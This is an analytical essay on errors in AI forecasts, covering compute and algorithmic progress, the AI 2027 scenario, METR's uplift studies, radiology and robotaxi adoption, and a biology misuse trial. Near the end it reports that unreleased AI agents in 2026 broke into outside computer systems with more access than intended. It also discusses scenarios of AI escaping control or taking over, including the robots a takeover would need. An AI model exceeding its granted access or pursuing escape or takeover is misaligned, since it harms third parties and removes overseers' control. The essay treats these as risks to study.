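Fast algorithmic progress also weakens limits on chips. If governments held every developer to a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need with today's algorithms, efficiency gains of 30% a year would make up the difference in 26 years. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take a little over six. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually restrict computers that people use for ordinary purposes.

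The limit might last longer than this suggests, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says Davidson's model counts computing power for experiments as an input to AI research. If researchers had fewer chips to experiment with, efficiency might stop tripling. How well a limit would work therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on large experiments, which the growth rate alone can't show.

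The displacement and rapid self-improvement claims depend on how many copies of a system can run at once. Developers can use the chips that trained a system to run it afterwards. If training takes 10³³ operations over 100 days, and each copy then uses 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same chips could run about 12 billion copies, more than the number of people alive. If training takes only 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses the same amount of computation, they could run 12 million. That would still be an enormous number of AI researchers, but not enough to replace most workers. So if Cotra overestimated the computation needed for training, such a system will arrive sooner, but the first developer to build one may be able to run fewer copies. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference by reducing the computation each copy needs.

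The error affects when dangerous systems could arrive, but not how hard they would be to control. Cotra's calculation estimates when developers can afford to train a system, not what aims it would have or whether it would resist correction. Faster growth in effective compute is therefore a reason to raise Carlsmith's figure for the timing premise, but not his figure for how hard safe systems are to build, unless the earlier date leaves researchers too little time to learn how to build them.

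If the answer came first, and a pull towards respectable conclusions at Open Philanthropy made Cotra's date later, the same pull could have lowered Carlsmith's original estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Both later revised their estimates in the more alarming direction, which fits this explanation. But they could also have done so because they thought harder about AI or were persuaded by better arguments, so the revisions are weak evidence that either of them had been deferring to respectable opinion.

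## Errors about software progress

AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was further off on software than on computing power. AI systems improved at programming more slowly than the scenario predicted, and they did less to speed up AI research. A mistake about software matters more to arguments about danger than a mistake about chips, because the claim that AI will rapidly improve itself depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is called R&D uplift.

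### How the scenario works

The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that wants to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. It therefore concentrates on AI that can help with AI research:

1. OpenBrain trains an AI system that is good at programming, and its researchers use the system to write code for their experiments.
2. The researchers get through more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner.
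3. Those algorithms go into the next system, which can do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

In the scenario, by the end of 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI takes over all the coding early in 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year.

Doubling the speed of coding doesn't double the speed of research, because researchers also have to decide what to test and work out what the results mean. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked through the conversion for Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He used a standard formula from economics:

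research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI, which Kwa put at half. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, each researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But AI may need more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's data is 1.83 times as many. If that is right, and AI also helps less with the most important code, the gain is only about twofold. Kwa's best guess for the gain was a factor of 2.5.

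AI research also needs chips to run experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power stays the same, the overall speedup equals the researchers' speedup raised to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers would then speed up research overall by a factor of about 1.8. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Eight times as much code may therefore mean less than twice as much progress, and a forecaster who mistakes faster coding for equally faster research will expect a take-off much too soon.

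### What went wrong in 2025

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure combines several kinds of error.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%.

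Another discrepancy came from an error in a graph that the group had published. METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate grew at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model. Anyone who checked the forecast against the graph would have thought it about 50% too fast, although the model was almost exactly right on this measure.

However, a forecast can be right about time horizons and still be wrong about dates. The old model put the time horizon needed to stay on the scenario's schedule at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the group's newer model puts it at about a year.

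R&D uplift was behind mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Its estimates for the end of 2025 were similar to its original estimates for that starting point.

### METR's trials with developers

The most careful evidence about uplift in early 2025 comes from a randomised trial. From February to June that year, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed their planned tasks, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Kwa notes that the developers nevertheless thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

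The result makes self-reports hard to trust, and most other estimates of uplift rely on them. It doesn't show that AI slowed research at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the developers studied knew their own code very well and some had little practice with AI tools.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

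METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while AI agents were running, which made their time hard to record. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find developers who will work without it.

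### A wrong starting level or a wrong growth rate

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 20% faster today and will make it 40% faster in nine months. In fact, the speedup is 10% today and 20% nine months later. It doubled, as predicted. But someone who grades the forecast by how far reality has moved along the predicted path will find no progress, because the speedup has only reached the forecast's starting level.

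Something similar happened with AI 2027. Estimated uplift at the end of 2025 was about what the scenario had predicted for eight or nine months earlier. If uplift grows at the predicted rate from there, it will stay eight or nine months behind. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, the delay will grow, with full automation of coding coming about 11 months late and superintelligence about 18 months late. The AI Futures Project's single figure for pace can't distinguish these cases, and the project's staff later acknowledged that the revised starting value made "pace" a less natural way to describe uplift.

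If AI contributes less to research at the start than forecast, better AI arrives later, and this feedback can also slow later growth. The effect is small while AI speeds up research only a little.

In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group published a simple model that separates the current level of uplift from its growth rate. In the model, the extra speed that AI gives programmers (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace a company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. With those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The table shows how the wait changes with the present uplift and the doubling time.

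| Coding uplift now | Doubling time of the extra speed | Wait until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 26 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months |

If the extra speed is half what Kokotajlo thinks, the wait is one doubling time longer, however far away the goal is. If the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles. The low figure of 1.04, which is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and is based on METR's second experiment, adds nearly two years because the extra speed starts at 4% instead of 100%.

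Surveys can help estimate how fast the coding uplift from AI is growing even if they misstate its size. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the exaggeration cancels out when a forecaster compares two surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, so the extra speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The AI Futures Project adjusted for an unusually strong model in the second survey and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. But the earlier figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is an average calculated in a different way, so some of the growth may come from those differences.

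### Forecasts move earlier again

The AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, then shortened them in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for AI that could replace human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the second-quarter update, the group judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace, and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. The scenario placed automated coding 21 months after its publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027.

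The group estimated the date in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and got similar answers, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits it may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views. Eli Lifland still wanted to lengthen the model's dates to allow for unknown mistakes. In 2025 he had put a similar milestone in 2030 when the group's model gave December 2028, and he thought his later date had turned out better. In November, as the first section described, he moved his median to 2027.

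Most of the new evidence that autumn came from Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the 11 weeks METR spent examining the company's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

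If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI 2027 predicted 1.9 for the end of 2026, so the speedup from AI may have caught up with the scenario after a slow start. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speedup several months ahead of AI 2027. That seems too strong, since part of the acceleration has other causes and METR's range is wide.

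Several doubts remain:

- The test scores may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Allowing for this, he reads the scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were not METR's main evidence.
- Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made the work harder to check but said the details could help other companies go faster.
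- METR's baseline may be too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, so messier work may have sped up less.

Epoch AI's index of the best publicly tested models had shown steady growth in September. METR's figures included three unreleased Anthropic models, which could explain why it saw an acceleration that outsiders had not. But Anthropic's speedup looks smaller relative to its rivals than to its own past, so the company may partly have been catching up. If Ord's figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration too, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and uplift is still well behind AI 2027's prediction.

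### Anthropic's own evidence

The company's statements were mixed for much of the year. In April it described the speedup as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August it still said the pace of progress had less than doubled. A month later it published the figure mentioned earlier, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development.

These statements are compatible because the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large pieces under closer direction in at least 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to make such measurements. If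 people still take a week to choose the next experiment, or the experiment has to wait for chips, handing over the coding won't remove the delay.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people judge their own speedup badly.

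By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research as a whole almost four times as fast, which is above METR's entire range. Either the staff were exaggerating or chips limit research more than the formula assumes.

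In August Anthropic put the increase below twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's latest filing for its stock-market listing said it had crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one, partly because of what it expected from its next models. In September sceptics could fairly cite the finding of no twofold acceleration, but that is no longer the company's position.

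### Whether faster research can sustain itself

A doubling in pace leads to runaway improvement only if AI adds research capacity faster than further improvements get harder to find.

Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If researchers were the only input to research, effort would also double, and efficiency would then double another r times. Each doubling of efficiency would come sooner than the last if r were more than 1, and later if r were less than 1.

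But experiments also need chips. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only about 46%. The strength of the feedback is then 0.55 × r, which has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips, so r has to be above about 1.8.

An underestimate of algorithmic progress can strengthen the danger claim. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has been doubling every year. Bio Anchors assumed a 30% annual efficiency gain. At that rate, efficiency doubles 0.38 times a year, so r is 0.38 and the feedback strength is about 0.2. If efficiency actually triples each year, r is 1.58 and the strength is about 0.9, close to the threshold of 1. Someone who dismissed rapid self-improvement because they believed the lower rate would have to reconsider.

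The correction matters less if the extra progress came from extra effort. If research effort had been growing fourfold a year instead of twofold, a tripling of efficiency would give a strength of only about 0.4. To judge whether fast progress makes a runaway more likely, people need to know how much effort went into it, and companies rarely publish that.

Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is just enough. He still expects AI to improve very quickly, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

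He wrote in September, before METR published its findings. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against his estimate, but METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in its conclusion. Even without a bottleneck, 12 months may not be long enough to reach superintelligence.

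### What a miss would mean for the danger claim

If AI 2027's dates pass because uplift started lower than the scenario assumed, rapid self-improvement may still come later. That lower starting point accounts for most of the 2025 shortfall. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the scenario's first model also left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. That error matters more to the danger claim, because it made the feedback look stronger than the model's assumptions justified. Anyone who believed in runaway self-improvement because of that model should have become less sure on learning of the omission, even if the dates had turned out right.

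The most informative failure would be if AI took over nearly all of the coding at a leading company, and then most of the research, but progress didn't speed up much. This would be direct evidence against the claim that AI can rapidly improve itself. If people are still doing most of the work when the predicted date passes, that claim hasn't been tested yet.

The direction of the error has also changed. METR's first trial suggested that early estimates of uplift were too high, so it was reasonable to become more doubtful about rapid self-improvement. In 2026, by contrast, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi. After METR's November report, he said he had been seriously wrong. Estimates have now been both too high and too low, which suggests that uplift is hard to measure more than it suggests that people generally exaggerate AI.

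### Dangers that don't need a runaway

The misuse claim depends on AI being good at particular harmful tasks, whether or not it can improve itself. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 AI would be good at hacking and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI Futures Project found R&D uplift behind schedule, but in the same grading it judged AI's ability to help human hackers very strong and its biological abilities on track. OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels because of biological risks. Dismissing the whole scenario because research had not sped up enough would have meant dismissing those predictions too.

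Anthropic has described a future in which AI keeps making people more productive but humans still direct the research. The Decoder reports that in this scenario a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and Anthropic warns of authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns aimed at individuals. Many versions of the misuse and displacement claims would hold in this scenario.

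Loss of control doesn't require runaway progress either. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith expects AI to be far better than humans at most or all things before long, even without an intelligence explosion. If developers still can't tell what such systems are aiming for, Carlsmith's argument applies whether the systems arrive after six months of runaway progress or 15 years of steady work. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice and correct failures, so the danger might be smaller.

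The urgency claim depends most on speed. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI take-off appeared in the previous section, thinks it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes research, based on interviews with AI researchers, in which estimates of the speedup from automated research range from twofold to twentyfold. If ten years would separate the first seriously dangerous systems from ones that nobody could control at today's pace, a twofold speedup would leave five years to prepare, and a twentyfold speedup six months.

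## Errors about deployment

A forecaster can be right about when AI will be able to do a task and still be wrong about when anything changes as a result. People have to start using the system, and even then the expected effect may not follow. These misses get a lot of attention because anyone can see that the jobs AI was supposed to abolish still exist.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would outperform them. *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a retired radiologist's teaching site, also quotes a sentence that many retellings omit: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." That put his outer deadline at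 2026.

In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients would want, which he had not studied.

The prediction was only partly right. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that by 2017 a system called CheXNet was detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most of these detect a single problem in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. The models' accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

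General-purpose AI models can attempt any image, but at first they did badly on hard ones. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to people and to five leading models. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model 30%. The gap soon narrowed. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a second version with 200 cases, in which the best model found the right diagnosis almost as often as the radiologists did. This version also had a score that deducted points for confident mistakes, on which the radiologists got 989 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. Ten years after Hinton's prediction, AI was still not better than radiologists at difficult cases.

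AI was much further along in routine screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast-screening programme. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that the size of such a reduction depends on how many scans the people running the programme choose to let the AI sort.

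Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and hospitals can't fill their vacancies. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, in Radiology Business, reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

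### Why the jobs survived

Some of the reasons are simple obstacles to deployment. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. To get approval for software that works without a doctor, a company has to show that the software will reject scans it can't handle. Mousa explains that malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has checked, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

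Other reasons would remain even if all those rules disappeared. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images, so the true share may be higher. Demand for scans can also rise when faster reading lowers their cost. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, each scan took less time to read, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

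These two facts can explain much of what happened. Suppose that reading takes 36% of a radiologist's time and that AI cuts reading time by 44%, as in the Swedish trial. Each scan then takes about 16% less of the radiologist's time, and the same staff can handle 19% more scans. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the hospital still needs 5% more radiologists. Even if AI did all of the reading, the same staff could handle only 56% more scans, and demand grew by more than that in the eight years after 2000. The calculation assumes that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans, which may not be true of teaching.

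Friction can also be too weak. In 1998 American regulators approved early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare kept paying the supplement until 2018. So how widely a system is used doesn't establish whether it works.

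The head of New York's public hospitals thinks regulation is now the main obstacle. In April 2026 he told a conference that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the rules allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He had breast cancer screening in mind, where the evidence for AI is strongest, and the change would save his hospitals a lot of money. Judging by the Decoder's figures, a hospital would probably still have good reason to keep its radiologists for difficult cases outside breast screening.

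### Hinton's own account

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His explanation defends the prediction but not his advice to stop training radiologists, since a coming change to a third of the job is no reason to close a training programme.

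A year later he was more candid, saying in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he was "way early". He said he had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job only interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

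Hinton has since applied the lesson about demand to a new forecast. He thinks call-centre workers will lose their jobs, because people won't complain much more when complaining gets easier. His interviewer answered that companies using AI for simple enquiries now let their staff spend longer on the difficult ones. If call-centre employment doesn't fall either, Hinton's corrected method has the same weakness as the old one.

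People often cite Hinton's missed prediction about radiologists to discount his warnings about AI escaping human control. He mistakenly treated one task as the whole job, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts mass unemployment by listing the tasks AI can do. His warnings about loss of control don't rely on that mistake. The miss may still be evidence about his judgement, because he was very sure of a conclusion that depended on matters outside his field. He was also too early about neural networks, his own subject, since AI hasn't overtaken radiologists on hard cases.

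Gans argues that the health of radiology should make people more confident about other jobs too, because radiology looked like the most likely place for AI to displace workers. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, agrees for the medium term but makes an exception for AGI. The exception matters because radiologists kept their jobs partly by doing things AI could not. If an AI could do those things too, only legal barriers and the preference for a human would protect their jobs.

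### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. The forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but that October he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written around the same time, concludes that the forecast had probably failed but calls the situation complicated. Its author thought AI was writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to company projects, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February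 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's figure of 90% seven months earlier, unless he was including code that was never merged.

On the narrow reading, the change came some months later than he predicted, but he was right about the direction. On the broad reading, he was wrong by much more, mainly because most companies adopt Anthropic's products more slowly than Anthropic does.

Even if the forecast had been correct, people could have learned little from it about the effects. When AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, staff there said it made them only 20–40% faster. Such a small gain is plausible. Suppose that programmers spend half their time writing code, and AI starts writing 90% of the lines. If the remaining lines are no harder than the rest, the job takes 55% as long as before. But if they are the difficult ones, and used to take half of the writing time, the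 job takes 75% as long, which makes programmers a third faster before counting the time they spend checking what the AI wrote.

Which reading matters depends on the danger. The Anthropic figure is more relevant to the claim about rapid self-improvement, because AI can speed up AI research if a few leading companies use it heavily, even if banks and insurers don't. For programmers' jobs, the industry figure matters more.

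Anthropic had also made a larger forecast, that AI would match or exceed Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The Redwood Research post gave this a probability of about 6%, but still said that such AI was more likely than not within ten years and that society was badly unprepared for it.

### Self-driving cars

Obstacles that come from the software are harder to separate from those that come from the rules in self-driving cars than in radiology. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin and an employee in the passenger seat of each. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and then expanded a few cities at a time.

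Regulation does not explain all of the delay. Texas law already allowed cars with no human on board when Tesla put employees in its cars, and that caution is evidence that the cars were not yet reliable enough. Waymo's slow growth is harder to interpret, since the company needed permits in some states and expensive cars and detailed maps everywhere.

It also takes a long time to find out how safe such a car is. About 1.09 people die in road crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. If deaths occur at random at rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which at the American rate falls to 5% when n is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles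 an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A regulator who waits for proof delays deployment because nobody yet knows whether the car is good enough.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, fits both explanations, because a regulator took its cars off the road over how one of them had driven. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

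One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what operators would do if the rules disappeared. New York's hospital chief says he would replace radiologists. Texas let Tesla operate without a person in the car, but Tesla kept one there. The question may not be answerable yet where operators have never had the choice.

The unreliability that keeps AI out of hospitals and off the roads is weak protection against misuse. A taxi company can't accept one fatal mistake in a few million miles, but a hacker can accept many failures if it's easy to try again. A system that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts.

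### When adoption was faster than forecast

Anyone who had learned from radiology to expect slow adoption would have been surprised by 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for that year. Only one of their five median forecasts for test scores, the one for programming, was too high, even though the group seemed likely to overestimate AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

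Respondents did worse on revenue, predicting a combined annual rate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that was about half of the actual figure. The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Many seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it reached $30.4 billion.

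Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had set nearly every test score too high and had forecast revenue too low, at about $17 billion. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Applying the same growth to the better starting figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, and she accepts that on this basis she was only somewhat too pessimistic.

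Revenue measures how much customers were willing to pay for AI, which can differ from how much they benefited. A hospital can buy AI, scan more patients and hire more radiologists, so a forecaster who looks only at AI sales or only at employment will be misled. The same respondents underestimated how fast companies would buy AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

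### Whether slow adoption limits harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption makes AI less dangerous. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and changing how organisations work, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They think a system will have to prove itself on unimportant decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, so people should catch a system that badly misunderstands its instructions while the damage is small.

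Their view of misuse is similar. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud, so they would rely more on defences elsewhere, such as filters that protect the recipient.

The history of mammogram software is a problem for the part of this argument that relies on testing. Doctors used the software on most American mammograms for years although it did not help them find more cancers. They also relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer, and keeping a person in charge helps less when that person stops checking for what the software missed.

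The AI Futures Project objected in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. The two sides later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together, agreeing that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can match people at essentially all mental work, and that a system that can do this would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it will arrive soon.

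Kokotajlo had made a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that what matters is when people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, and that this could happen before economic growth speeds up. Many people had planned to use faster growth as a sign that AI was close to being dangerous. But an AI that was very good at research, strategy or persuasion could give its developer, or itself, decisive power while most companies were still working out how to use the previous version.

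Cotra's forecasts for 2026 rest on the same reasoning. She gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of the year some group of AI systems would be operating beyond anyone's control, even against a determined effort by the US military. Most of that probability came from the possibility that a company would automate its AI research midway through the year and set off an intelligence explosion. The company could do this by using its own AI, without any outside customers.

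There is already some evidence that harm can come before adoption. In 2026, unreleased AI agents that companies were still testing or training broke into or interfered with outside computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these failures were small and that people noticed them, which is how their process of gradual testing is meant to work. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that an untested system has little access to the world, and these agents had more access than their developers intended.

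The slow spread of robots could make a complete AI takeover harder, even if it did nothing to prevent an AI from escaping control. To do without people, an AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running. Cotra thought it would have to start with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies currently produce, or with other machines it could adapt.

### A laboratory trial

The closest equivalent to the radiology evidence for the misuse claim is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little experience attempted tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

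AI models were scoring well on written biology tests by then, so this looks like another capability that didn't have the expected effect. The median respondent to the survey of forecasts for 2025 gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released at the end of that year, could meaningfully help people with basic training to create such a threat. The trial tested older models, and no trial of comparable size has tested the newer ones.

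The result is also less reassuring than the percentages suggest, because they represent only about four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. If AI had doubled the number who finished, from five to ten, a trial this small could not reliably have distinguished that from luck. The people with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it didn't test people who already had some skill.

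Most of the barriers that protected radiologists would not stop someone planning an attack, who doesn't need insurance, a licence or payment from Medicare. The attacker's obstacles are a lack of materials and practical skill. Better AI might supply some of the skill, and a forecaster who applies the lesson of radiology to misuse has to explain why it wouldn't.

### Which dangers need wide adoption

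The misuse claim depends on only a few capable users, and one successful attack could be enough. The rapid self-improvement claim requires only one company that uses its own AI for research. The effect of slow adoption on the loss-of-control claim is less clear. Carlsmith's argument concerns deployed systems, and if hospitals, armies and banks adopt AI slowly, fewer systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage. But deployment inside the company that built the system also counts, and slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent that.

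The same difference affects how much time there is to prepare. If AI becomes able to do most office work in 2030 and companies take ten years to adopt it, governments have until about 2040 to prepare for the full loss of those jobs. They don't have those ten years to prepare for an AI that is dangerous while still in its developer's data centre.

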